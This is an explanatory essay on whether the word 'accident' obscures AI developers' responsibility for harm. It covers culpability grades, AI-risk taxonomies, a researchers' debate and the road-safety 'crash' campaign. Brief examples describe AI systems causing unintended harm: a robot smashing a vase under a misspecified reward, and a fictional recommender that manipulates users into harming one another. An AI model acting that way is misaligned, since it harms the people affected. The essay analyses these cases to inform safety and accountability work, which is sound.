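# Whether calling AI harms "accidents" obscures developer responsibility

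## What "accident" means, and what the charge against the word claims

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm that nobody wanted, such as a self-driving test car killing a pedestrian or a medical chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, researchers, officials and journalists often call it an accident. Some critics object that the word makes people think of bad luck that no one could have foreseen, so they stop asking what the developer (the organisation that designs, trains and tests the system) did wrong. Defenders reply that an accident is a harm nobody intended, and that people blame one another for accidents every day. The disagreement is partly about English usage and partly about how people and institutions behave, and different evidence bears on each part.

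### Three things the word can convey

A child breaks a vase and tells a parent, "It was an accident." Olivier Coutu and Steven Byrnes argued over this example in the comments on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), a post in which the AI researcher David Krueger attacked the word "accident". ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.) The child might mean that nobody intended the breakage, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that nobody is to blame for it. A parent who answers "Well, you should have been more careful" has accepted that the child did not mean to do it, as Byrnes pointed out, but not that the child is blameless.

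Each of these can hold without the next. A child who kicks a football around the living room does not intend to break anything, but any adult could have predicted that something would break. Lawyers call a harm foreseeable if a reasonable person in the actor's position would have anticipated that general kind of harm. The person need not have anticipated the exact harm, such as which vase the ball would hit.

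"Nobody could have foreseen it" and "nobody is to blame" are closer in meaning, but they still differ. Suppose the child secretly takes the vase to a friend's house, handles it very carefully, and a sound-looking ceiling falls on it. Nobody could have predicted that, but the parents will probably blame the child anyway, because the vase should have been at home. People can also foresee a harm without being to blame for it. Parents who keep a vase in a house with small children can foresee that it may break one day, but few people would blame them for owning one.

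The ambiguity appears in dictionaries. One sense in Merriam-Webster's *accident* is an "unforeseen and unplanned event", and another is an unfortunate event "resulting especially from carelessness or ignorance". The second leaves much more room for blame. Merriam-Webster's *Simple Definition of accident*, for learners, has an example close to the vase: someone apologises for breaking a bowl and is told that it was just an accident. Here the word conveys forgiveness, though "just" and "That's OK" contribute. The same entry lists "an accident waiting to happen", a phrase for a dangerous person or thing, which would make no sense if accidents were by definition unforeseeable.

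In English law, calling a workplace injury an "accident" once helped the worker make the employer pay, which counts against the critics' argument. *What Is an Accident?*, by the barrister and surgeon Charles Corfield (1913), reviewed the cases that followed the Workmen's Compensation Acts. Before those Acts, an injured worker could claim against an employer only by proving negligence. Under the Acts, the worker had to show an injury by accident, whether or not the employer had been careless. Courts then had to decide what counted as an accident. They ruled that a ship's stoker who collapsed from heat stroke had suffered one, but that a caretaker poisoned by drains had not. Corfield also quoted an older legal definition, a mishap "not expected or designed", which applied whether or not another person's negligence had caused it.

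People distinguish between kinds of accident in their moral judgments from an early age. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* (Hilton and Kuhlmeier, 2019) reviews research that separates "true" accidents, which the person could not have controlled, from negligent ones, which the person could have prevented. In one study, ten-month-olds reached for a puppet that had harmed another by true accident over one that had done so on purpose, but showed no such preference for a negligent puppet. In another, three-year-olds rated unforeseeable accidents as less blameworthy than deliberate harm, but only six- and seven-year-olds did the same for foreseeable accidents. So people do not need a special vocabulary to blame someone for carelessness. But these experiments varied the facts of the harm rather than the word used for it, so they leave open whether people blame a careless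 act less when someone calls it an accident.

### The 2016 definition

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave "accident" a technical meaning in AI research. The paper, by six authors from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI, defines an accident as a situation in which a human designer had some task in mind and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

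"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by Amodei and colleagues, uses as its main illustration a robot that an engineer rewards for moving a box across a room. The robot gets nothing for leaving other objects alone, so it will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way. The engineer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also damage electrical sockets, walls and much else, and nobody can list every item. The paper sorts such failures by where the process went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, as with the box. The designer may know the right objective but lack the resources to check often whether the system is meeting it. Or the objective may be correct and the system may still act badly because it learned from too little data or poorly chosen data.

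The definition therefore doesn't clearly support either side. The abstract attributes accidents to "poor design", and the introduction lists among their causes that "we" were "not careful about the learning process". Both phrases implicate the people who built the system. The word "unexpected" means only that the designer didn't expect the result, and the definition leaves open whether the designer should have. The robot example suggests that the designer often should have. An engineer who never thought about this vase could still have known that a robot rewarded only for speed tends to break things, especially after six researchers had published the point.

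Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, objected to using the designer's intent as the standard. They argued that companies that try out unfinished self-driving cars on public roads are running a public test and should expect the cars to fail. A crash then departs from the design but is not much of a surprise. They also described harms that involve no departure from the design. Facial recognition systems need millions of faces for training and testing, so the method itself involves a loss of privacy. Someone who looks only for gaps between intention and result would miss that loss, even though the developer chose it.

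### The ladder of culpability

Criminal lawyers distinguish several grades of fault, not just whether a person meant the harm. The best-known American scale is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The Code has four grades of culpability, and a separate provision allows some offences that require none. The examples below all involve the same imaginary chatbot, which advises hospital staff on doses.

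| Rung | State of mind | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actor's conscious object is to cause the harm | The developer trains the chatbot to recommend a lethal dose to a chosen patient |
| Knowledge | The actor is practically certain that the harm will follow, whether or not the actor wants it | The developer knows that the chatbot always gives a fatal dose of one common drug, and sells it unrepaired |
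| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Testers report occasional overdoses, and managers read the report and release the chatbot to meet a deadline |
| Negligence | The actor should have noticed such a risk and did not | Nobody at the firm thinks to check the doses, though any careful maker of medical software would |
| No fault | The actor took reasonable care | The firm checks the doses thoroughly, and an error that no reasonable test would have caught kills a patient |

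A developer is reckless if they saw the risk and went ahead anyway, and negligent if they should have seen it but didn't. For criminal liability, the *Model Penal Code* requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable conduct in both cases. If a statute doesn't specify a state of mind, the Code requires prosecutors to prove at least recklessness, so negligence is not enough. In civil law, where the usual remedy is compensation, negligence has the broader meaning of failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken.

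Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, however careful one was. It covers even harm that was nobody's fault, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, much as the compensation Acts did for injured workers. A negligent developer, by contrast, has done something wrong. People sometimes confuse strict liability with negligence because neither requires the actor to have noticed the danger.

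Philosophers disagree about whether failing to notice a risk can deserve moral blame. Santiago Amaya, in *Negligence: its moral significance*, observes that everyday blame clearly extends beyond voluntary wrongdoing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes an opposing family of views, which trace blame back to some moment when the person knew better. Accepting such a view would mean giving up most ordinary judgments of blame, which is a serious drawback, but the disagreement makes negligence a less secure basis for blame in ethics than in law. A critic who says that "accident" hides a developer's negligence is assuming that negligence is blameworthy.

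### What the pair "accident" and "misuse" leaves out

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) described dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse as the prevailing approach. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, and accidents meant harm from systems that behaved in unintended ways. Misuse covers the top rung of the ladder, so "accident" has to cover nearly everything below it. The managers who read the report of overdoses and released the chatbot anyway fall under the same heading as the firm that took every care in testing. The division has no separate categories for recklessness and negligence, and it is unclear where a harm that the developer knew about but did not want belongs.

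The ladder also helps show a second difficulty, which is that "misuse" usually describes the user's conduct, while the question about responsibility concerns the developer's. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning, and the developer had ignored warnings that it would help with such plans, the event involves both misuse by the criminal and recklessness by the developer. A scheme that classifies the event only as misuse leaves out the developer's part.

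Zwetsloot and Dafoe had a different complaint, that the pair drew attention to the last step before a harm and away from structural risk, which comes from incentives and competition and would remain even if one person or firm behaved differently. But their description of the accident perspective gives the word's defenders some support. They wrote that this perspective directs attention to the "patience, competence or caution of an engineer", and people are routinely blamed for lacking those qualities.

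More recent schemes have more categories, but most still lack one for a careless developer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, partly by which actor has bad intent. In misuse the user does, in misalignment the AI system does, and in a mistake nobody does. The paper gives the complexity of the real world as the key driver of mistakes. The developer appears in these definitions chiefly as the party whose wishes the user or the system went against. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by whether "primary responsibility" lies with people who use AI to do harm, AI systems themselves, or complex interactions between systems. Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is an exception, as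 it counts organisational failure as a separate pathway and mentions unsafe deployment choices and fragmented responsibility.

None of this proves that the people who drew up these schemes wanted to shield developers, or that the schemes do so. Shah and colleagues say they grouped risks by the countermeasures each needs, and that their four areas are not exhaustive. An engineer choosing a countermeasure may not need to distinguish recklessness from negligence, but the missing distinction matters when someone uses the same terms to decide who should answer for a harm.

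### Four claims inside one charge

The charge against the word is a chain of four claims that critics often present as one. Some of the claims can be true while others are false, and no single kind of evidence settles them all.

The starting claim is that "accident" implies blamelessness. This is a claim about meaning, so dictionaries, examples of use and surveys of how people understand the word are all relevant evidence. The dictionary evidence is mixed, as the bowl and the "accident waiting to happen" show. In *Accidents and acts of God*, a history of the term, Loimer and Guarnieri (1996) note that people interested in public health already knew in the 1600s that unintended injuries were neither random nor unexpected. Loimer and Guarnieri still worry that, without a clear definition, people rely on a possibly distorted image instead. A survey can test whether they do.

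Critics then infer that people who hear the word "accident" blame the developer less. This does not follow from the word's meaning alone. A hearer might think the word implies innocence but dismiss it as an excuse, or might deny that it implies innocence and still blame the developer less. The right test is an experiment in which researchers describe the same event to everyone, randomly assign the label, and compare the blame. The amount of damage must also stay the same, because it can affect blame. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, describe how the psychologist Jean Piaget told children about a well-meaning character who accidentally broke 15 cups and an ill-intentioned character who accidentally broke one. Children of six and seven thought the well-meaning character was naughtier.

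The third claim is that the word leads institutions to investigate less deeply and impose weaker remedies. An experiment on individual readers cannot establish this, since investigators and judges have legal duties and far more information than a headline gives. The relevant evidence is in official records and investigated cases, which can show what term an agency used, whether it examined the developer's decisions, and what penalties or changes followed. This evidence is limited because nobody can repeat the same investigation under another name. Public-health writers have made the claim about injuries in general. *Injuries are not accidents*, a 2014 article, suggests that thinking of injuries as accidents may partly explain why preventing them has had low priority. That is a conjecture about a cause, and the compensation Acts show that institutions can also attach stronger remedies to the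 word.

The last claim is that some other dividing line would serve better. It could be true even if the earlier claims failed, since a word can be harmless and still not help to sort cases. There is a legal precedent for this kind of change. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Model Penal Code urged legislatures to replace terms such as "maliciously", which had no fixed meaning, with the four defined grades. Judging the equivalent proposal for AI requires applying the rival lines to real cases to see which harms each would excuse and what drawbacks each would have. A test of foreseeability is open to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once one knows that it happened. Strict liability avoids that problem but makes careful developers liable on the same terms as careless ones.

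## The dispute among AI safety researchers

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse led governments to consider too few remedies. They did not object to how the word "accident" distributes blame. Four years later, David Krueger took up their idea of structural risk and also argued that calling harms "accidents" absolves developers. Several AI safety researchers responded, and one of them argued that describing harms as structural may excuse developers more easily than calling them accidents does.

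### The last link and the steep slope

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to looking only at the last step before a harm, whether a user's malicious act or a system's misbehavior, because the chain of causes may be much longer. People who look only at that step think of remedies aimed at it, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals.

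The accident and misuse perspectives also assume that a change in one agent would have made a large difference, for example if the malicious user had lost access to the system or the engineer had been more careful. The structural perspective assumes instead that in many situations the risk would stay about the same, presumably because someone else under the same pressures would make a similar choice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, adds that many different people could set off the avalanche, so preventing it by controlling individuals would mean stopping all of them.

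Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to decide on mobilisation quickly and all at once. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as their designers intended.

Incentives can also shape what people do with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of the 2018 Uber crash, which they traced partly to competitive and career pressure on the engineers. They named regulation and legal liability as the usual domestic ways to change such pressures, and noted that no authority could impose the equivalent on states. Liability changes incentives by making somebody answer for the harm, so their structural remedies include holding people responsible. They offered the structural perspective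 as a complement to the accident and misuse perspectives.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* goes further and treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a class of risks. One event can involve an incompetent engineer, a malicious user and bad incentives, so on this view it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

### Krueger's argument

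Krueger did give a proportion. He wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change", and that he was dismayed so few of his colleagues saw it that way. His post is short and he labelled it "quick thoughts", so the argument needs some reconstruction:

1. When a technology can do serious harm to outsiders and no regulation makes its developers take that harm into account, irresponsible, reckless or negligent deployment is the default. AI is such a technology.
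2. The people who research, develop and deploy it should know better, and some of them almost certainly do. Good intentions do not excuse them, and neither does failing to predict the particular way in which a system goes wrong.
3. "Accident" makes the resulting harm sound unpredictable, when in fact the risk was obvious and people did not take it seriously enough.
4. "Misuse" makes it sound as though a villain wanted the harm. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.
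5. So neither word describes the problem accurately, and people should stop dividing AI risk between them, at least without caveats.

Krueger's first premise is about economics and regulation. The second is a moral claim that fits the legal idea of foreseeability. Only the premises about "accident" and "misuse" are about language. A reader could accept everything Krueger wrote about developers' conduct and still deny that the word "accident" conceals it, which was roughly the position in several of the replies.

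Krueger later added two notes to the post. In one he accepted that people can use "accident" for any result that nobody deliberately selected, but denied that they usually do. In the other he explained that he mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and that nearly every written use he could recall supported that dichotomy. This much narrower objection does not apply to a writer who calls something an accident and goes on to discuss negligence and incentives.

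Some later evidence supports his view of how the word is used. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes accidents as harms that occur despite developers "having good intentions and following reasonable safety practices". By that definition, harm caused by a careless developer is not an accident. Yet in the same discussion of accidents, *The AI Risk Spectrum* criticizes AI developers because they often "move fast and break things" instead of adopting the safety norms of high-stakes industries, so it does not keep to the blameless sense of the word.

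The division between accidents and misuse has also lasted, though not everywhere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that people often categorise AI risks as one or the other. However, its suggested measures for unintentional harms include better accountability mechanisms, which suggests that not everyone sees such harms as nobody's fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and warns that these categories overlap. "Malfunction" doesn't suggest bad luck, but it describes what the system did and gives no more information about the developer than "accident".

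### What the replies establish

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, told Krueger that "accident" usually made him think of a painfully obvious risk that nobody had mitigated. He thought anyone used to industrial accidents would hear it that way. His wording differs slightly from Krueger's, as he pointed out, since a company can take a danger seriously and still fail to control it. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, cited aviation as an industry that calls its losses accidents and works hard to prevent them. These replies show that "accident" does not always suggest an unpredictable event. They are weaker evidence about the general public, because Wentworth was describing people who already know how industrial accidents happen.

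Sebastian Farquhar saw no real disagreement between Wentworth and Krueger. To Farquhar, "accident" implies that nobody was negligent, while Krueger was worried about harms that people cause negligently without intending them, which would fall between accident and misuse. Others in the discussion disputed Farquhar's definition of "accident", but negligent harms lack a category of their own under either definition. Defining an accident as any unintended harm groups negligent harms with blameless ones, while Farquhar's definition leaves them outside both accident and misuse.

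In Rob Bensinger's version of the distinction, "accident" refers only to intention, so it covers a wide range of cases. Suppose someone tries to use AI to become a dictator but cannot make the system do what they want, and it causes a catastrophe they did not intend. Bensinger would count this as accident risk, because what the person wanted no longer affects the outcome. This is a sensible way to sort cases for an engineer who studies how people lose control of AI systems, but it puts a would-be dictator in the same category as a careful laboratory, which is a problem for someone deciding who deserves blame.

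Steven Byrnes tested the claim about meaning against ordinary speech. In one example, a driver takes a dare to keep his eyes closed for 20 seconds and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. The word "accidentally" sounds natural there, yet nobody would think the driver blameless. Byrnes also cited the commission President Jimmy Carter set up after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The commission had "Accident" in its title and assigned plenty of blame in its report. Olivier Coutu replied that "accidentally" and "an accident" work differently, because people say someone accidentally locked themselves out of the house but would hardly call the event an accident. This is a fair objection to the IKEA example but doesn't apply to Three Mile Island, where the commission used the noun. However, an official inquiry has evidence and a duty to examine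 it, which a casual listener lacks.

By the end of their exchange, Byrnes and Coutu turned out to agree that "it was an accident" tells the listener the harm was unintentional, and that this can reduce blame. Byrnes meant that it reduces blame compared with deliberate harm. Hardly anyone suspects AI developers of wanting a catastrophe, so a word that only rules out malice should barely change how much they are blamed. The objection to "accident" holds only if the word lowers blame below what carelessness deserves. None of the commenters had evidence on whether it does. They relied on their own sense of the language, and Byrnes allowed that their differences might come from regional dialect or professional habit.

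Byrnes also wanted to use "accident" as a short term for the case in which an AI system kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on. In his experience, newcomers who hear about existential risk from AI tend to assume that somebody will cause the disaster on purpose, however often he tells them otherwise. Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and elsewhere in the discussion he suggested "unintentional" as a better word in most cases. "Unintentional" would serve Byrnes's purpose with less suggestion of bad luck, but like "accident", it would not distinguish a reckless developer from a careful one.

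There was more agreement about the dichotomy between accident and misuse. Byrnes agreed with Krueger that it is a poor one for existential risk. He imagined two countries that each use advanced AI to win a war, with humanity dying in the crossfire. The systems would have done roughly what the generals wanted, and he did not think either side's behaviour was necessarily misuse. A commenter called zeshen also thought the terms should not serve as a dichotomy, but defended them as a guide to countermeasures, since better safety protocols might prevent a death from a real gun mistaken for a prop, and better legislation might prevent a school shooting.

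Finding a replacement was harder. When Evan Murphy proposed "gross negligence" or "recklessness", Bensinger objected that a machine-learning researcher who does not feel reckless at work would think the warning was meant for someone else. People would then argue about developers' psychology instead of the properties of the AI. This is a good objection to "recklessness", which in law requires awareness of the risk, but a weaker one to "negligence", because a developer can feel diligent and still be negligent. But Bensinger was predicting how researchers would react to the word, and they may not know its legal meaning.

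Bensinger thought the main problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor. People use the word for broken plates, so it seems too small for the destruction of the world. Murphy suggested that "catastrophic accident risk" would solve that problem, and it probably would. But "catastrophic" conveys only the size of the harm, so it wouldn't address the objection that "accident" hides fault.

### How "structural" can excuse

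Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the most serious objection to Krueger. Shah wrote that when a company deploys a product, "accident" seems much closer to an accusation, because people ask why the company did not deal with the problem. People speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural" suggested to Shah that the fault lay in the structure rather than with any particular person or organisation. Shah agreed that outside the deployment of technologies and products, "accident" does convey a lack of blame.

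The Boeing example shows that people can call something an accident and still blame a company for it, but it is less clear that this answers Krueger. The 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website of the superintelligence risk book If Anyone Builds It, attributes them to flaws in a flight control system that management knew about and downplayed. Anyone who has heard that has a reason to blame Boeing, whatever the crashes are called. Krueger was writing about "accident risk", the possibility of a future harm. There are no investigators' findings about a future harm to correct a misleading impression, so the word "accident" may have more influence on how people see it.

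Krueger called Shah's comment a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical argument against structural language. He still thought "structural" was often the better description. He worried that "accident" leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less so. This worry is in tension with his original post, because listeners who conclude that developers should have been more careful are already blaming them, so the word has not absolved anyone. Perhaps some listeners hear "accident" as bad luck and others as poor workmanship. In that case Krueger has two separate objections, and evidence that one applies to a particular listener would be evidence that the other does not.

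Shah's own later work contains an example of the problem. A diagram in a paper by Shah, Farquhar, Dafoe and others summarises structural risks as harms from interactions between many agents in which "no single agent is at fault". The paper's text instead defines a harm as structural if correcting a single person or AI system would not have been enough to prevent it.

A harm can meet the definition in the text without clearly fitting the phrase in the diagram. For example, three companies might each know that their product is unsafe and release it anyway because they expect the other two to do so. No single company could have prevented the harm by holding back, so the case meets the definition. But each company knowingly took a serious risk, and most people would say that all three were at fault. The phrase in the diagram is true of this case only if it means that no single company was solely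 at fault. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean that nobody was at fault.

Shah and colleagues also leave structural risks outside the scope of their plan, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot easily create. They add that some of their technical work should still help regulators. This limit is reasonable for a technical paper, but it means that a developer's safety plan leaves the problem of competitive pressure on developers largely to other people.

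The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023) tried to avoid such gaps in *TASRA* by classifying large-scale harms by accountability. One branch of their decision tree, "willful indifference", covers creators who anticipate widespread harm as a side effect of seeking profit or influence and let it happen. In their fictional example, a company's automated testing learns to attract users by making existing users cause problems for one another. Some employees complain, but it never seems like a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. The company's conduct doesn't fit well under either "accident" or "misuse".

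However, the tree's first question is whether one unified group was primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm goes under "diffusion of responsibility", together with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and briefly removed more than a trillion dollars from the value of the US stock market. The questions about what the creators expected come later and apply only to unified creators, so harm from three wilfully indifferent companies would be classified the same way as harm from three that had no idea of the danger. Even for unified creators, Critch and Russell ask only what the creators expected, not what they should have expected, so the tree has no branch for negligence.

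*No One to Blame* (2026), a framework for cases in which nobody ends up answering for what an AI system did, distinguishes diffuse accountability from blame deflection. Accountability can become diffuse when so many teams, roles and levels of management share it that nobody can identify one actor who should answer for the result. People deflect blame when they shift accountability to others, or to the AI as though it were an actor. Saying "the incentives were bad" may accurately describe diffuse accountability, but it can also be a way to deflect blame. To tell which it is, one has to find out who made the decisions and what they knew.

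### Whether incentives excuse the people who follow them

Critics of "accident" therefore face a dilemma, because the word may make some listeners think of bad luck, while replacing it with "structural" may make some think the cause is spread so widely that no one is responsible. The second problem can be solved in principle, because explaining why someone made a choice does not by itself excuse it.

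Incentives explain a choice by showing what made it attractive, but an excuse has to show something more, such as that the person could not reasonably have been expected to choose differently. The prospect of money explains most thefts but rarely excuses them. Likewise, in the avalanche example, a steep slope explains why one hiker's step was enough to bring the snow down. A hiker who read a warning sign and crossed anyway is at fault, and the park authority is at fault if it knew of the danger when it routed the trail there. A hiker who had no warning is probably not at fault. The slope is equally steep in all these cases, so its steepness cannot settle who is to blame.

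A common defence is that someone else would have built the technology anyway. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a cynical version, in which developers assume that others will build a superintelligence if they do not, so they might as well get rich first. Even if they are right, this shows only that one company's withdrawal would not prevent the harm, which was also true of each of the three companies above. The defence is stronger as an argument about remedies. If one company's restraint achieves little, blaming that company will not make anyone much safer, but a rule that binds all companies might.

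The assumption may also be wrong. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that people can race even when the incentives do not reward it. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If they contain soldiers, the winner gains nothing by being first. According to Grace, people use the supposed race to justify placing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination, and both justifications depend on what the incentives really are. A developer who cites competitive pressure as an excuse is therefore making a factual claim that others can check. If the claim is false, the developer may have been careless in believing it.

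People who mention incentives do not always make clear whether they are offering an excuse. *Incentives are for losers*, a post on the blog Experimental History, complains that such talk implies that obeying incentives is normal, or even noble. In an interview for The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge seemed to offer both an excuse and a criticism. He called the commercial pressure behind AI "unbearable". Taken literally, that would be an excuse, since nobody can be expected to withstand unbearable pressure. But he also said that easily bypassed safeguards on chatbots showed that commercial incentives had come before cautious development and testing, which sounds like a criticism of someone's priorities.

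Pressure can still reduce blame, though some people in a company face more of it than others. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* refused to call the Uber engineers' choice simply an accident, because they had put looking good ahead of safety, but acknowledged that their livelihoods may have been at risk. An engineer who fears dismissal has a better excuse than the executives who created the fear. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how a firm can pursue its financial interests against what its staff would naively prefer, for example by hiring people whose beliefs already suit it. This partly answers Bensinger, because a company's conduct may be reckless even though hardly anyone who works there feels reckless, and critics can direct the charge at the company.

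Many AI experts seem to accept both that competition makes AI more dangerous and that developers are responsible for the risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts gave competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems, an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. Only dangerous AI capabilities scored as high. Yet across all 24 risks, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other governance bodies. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by who can address a risk, who should, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Someone can have a duty to fix a problem without being to blame for it, so the survey is better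 evidence about what experts want developers to do than about how much experts blame developers.

Other writers offer a structural explanation and still assign blame. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He explains some of OpenAI's conduct in 2026 this way, but calls it reckless.

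Krueger has moved in that direction too. He now runs Evitable, whose mission he describes as ending "the reckless race to develop superintelligence". The phrase combines a term of blame, "reckless", with a structural one, "race", and leaves open whether every participant is reckless. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he wants governments to be primarily responsible for enforcement, which fits his view that developers will not become careful enough by themselves. In a commentary for Fortune, Krueger (2026) wrote that the public cannot rely on AI companies for protection and must demand it from them and from government.

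Krueger's accusation is most specific in *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a 2026 post about whether existing laws against endangering people cover AI development. He compares AI companies to someone who builds a bridge with substandard materials, and says that "doing a shoddy job on a safety-critical system" describes their practices well. The comparison fits a structural account of blame, because a rival's low bid might explain why a builder bought cheap steel, but few people would accept it as an excuse. Krueger, who notes that he is not a lawyer, expects American courts to be reluctant to speculate about technologies that might kill people in the future. He suggests that a case could start with harms AI has already contributed to, such as murders and suicides that chatbots encouraged.

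## The road-safety campaign to say "crash", and surveys that test its premise

Long before the dispute about AI, road-safety campaigners objected to the word "accident" on much the same grounds as Krueger. They argue that "car accident" makes road deaths sound like bad luck, so people blame drivers too little and tolerate dangerous streets. They want everyone to say "crash" instead. Their campaign has changed official vocabulary in several countries, and researchers have asked the public what "accident" conveys.

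### Employers, carmakers and "jaywalkers"

Campaigners take much of their history of the word "accident" from Peter Norton, a historian at the University of Virginia. In a WVXU radio interview, *When Cars Collide, Safety Advocates Say It's No 'Accident'* (2016), Norton said that factory work was dangerous a century ago and that employers gained a legal advantage by calling injuries accidents. Businesses also invented a cartoon worker called Otto Nobetter, and safety posters showed him being maimed and blown up through his own carelessness. Norton gave a similar account in a New York Times article, *It's No Accident* (Richtel, 2016). When traffic deaths rose sharply in the 1920s, he said, car-industry interests adopted the word to draw attention away from cars, and over time it came to excuse drivers too.

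The legal advantage of the word "accident" must have depended on the law in force, since under the English compensation Acts the word helped the worker instead. American states also passed compensation laws, which, according to Norton (2007) in *Street Rivals*, placed responsibility for industrial accidents on business owners. Norton writes that Otto Nobetter was used to shift some of that responsibility back to workers. The posters blamed workers by making accidents look like the result of stupidity.

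*Street Rivals* is mainly the history of a different word, "jaywalker". In the 1910s most city people thought streets belonged to everyone and blamed motorists for hitting pedestrians. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for a device on every car that would cut the engine at 25 miles per hour. Local car interests paid for a large campaign against the plan, and voters rejected it, but the scare convinced the industry that it had to change how people understood traffic deaths. Motoring groups popularised "jaywalker", from a slang term for a country bumpkin, as a name for pedestrians who crossed wherever they liked.

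The industry also tried to influence newspaper coverage. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, sent newspapers blank accident report forms and used the completed ones to supply statistics on who was at fault. Before the first forms had come back, George Graham, who proposed the scheme, announced that pedestrians were to blame for most accidents. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed that it was fashionable to attribute 70 to 90% of accidents to jaywalking, and he suspected the claim was a smokescreen.

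Everyone in this struggle could say "accident" and still blame somebody. In 1923 the Chicago Motor Club ran a paid newspaper piece titled "Who Is to Blame for Accidents?" In Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, a safety expert from the same year explains that juries in "accident cases" usually made the car's owner pay, whoever was responsible. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch, in a passage that the University of Virginia reprinted, called a driver's "plea of unavoidable accident" the perjury of a murderer. The newspaper would hardly have needed the word "unavoidable" if "accident" had already meant that. Norton may be right that the word later came to excuse drivers, but the events in *Street Rivals* are better evidence that an industry can redirect blame by supplying the statistics.

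### From the highway agency to the Associated Press

The modern objection owes much to William Haddon, an American traffic-safety expert who wanted to study road deaths as epidemiologists study disease. Norton told WVXU that Haddon thought the greatest obstacle was that people called the deaths accidents. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) began to say "crash" in the mid-1980s for a different reason. The group regards drunk driving as a choice and a crime, so it will not call the result an accident. Later campaigners have used both Haddon's argument about whether the harm could be prevented and MADD's about the driver's culpability.

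In June 1997 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration launched a campaign called "Crashes Aren't Accidents". The agency stopped using the word "accident" in its publications, speeches and dealings with the press. Automotive News (1997) reported that the agency had renamed its Accident Investigation Division the Crash Investigation Division and removed "accident" from the names of two databases while keeping their initials. The trade paper compared the change to Newspeak in George Orwell's *1984*. A lawyer at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, suggested that the agency explain how its own "rule-making accidents" occur.

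Doctors took up the cause next. Davis and Pless (2001), in *BMJ bans "accidents"*, announced that the British Medical Journal would no longer accept inappropriate uses of the word. They had found it in 1,559 of the journal's articles from the previous five years, in phrases such as "playground accidents" and "accidental drug overdoses". They objected to it because people often take an accident to be unpredictable and therefore unavoidable, whereas most injuries are predictable and preventable. Editors could make exceptions at their discretion, and authors could keep the word when citing the official classification of diseases. Davis and Pless also accepted that earthquakes and lightning strikes might seem to be bad luck, although even then people can often keep away from dangerous places. They could find no good general substitute, so they advised naming the event, as in "playground injuries".

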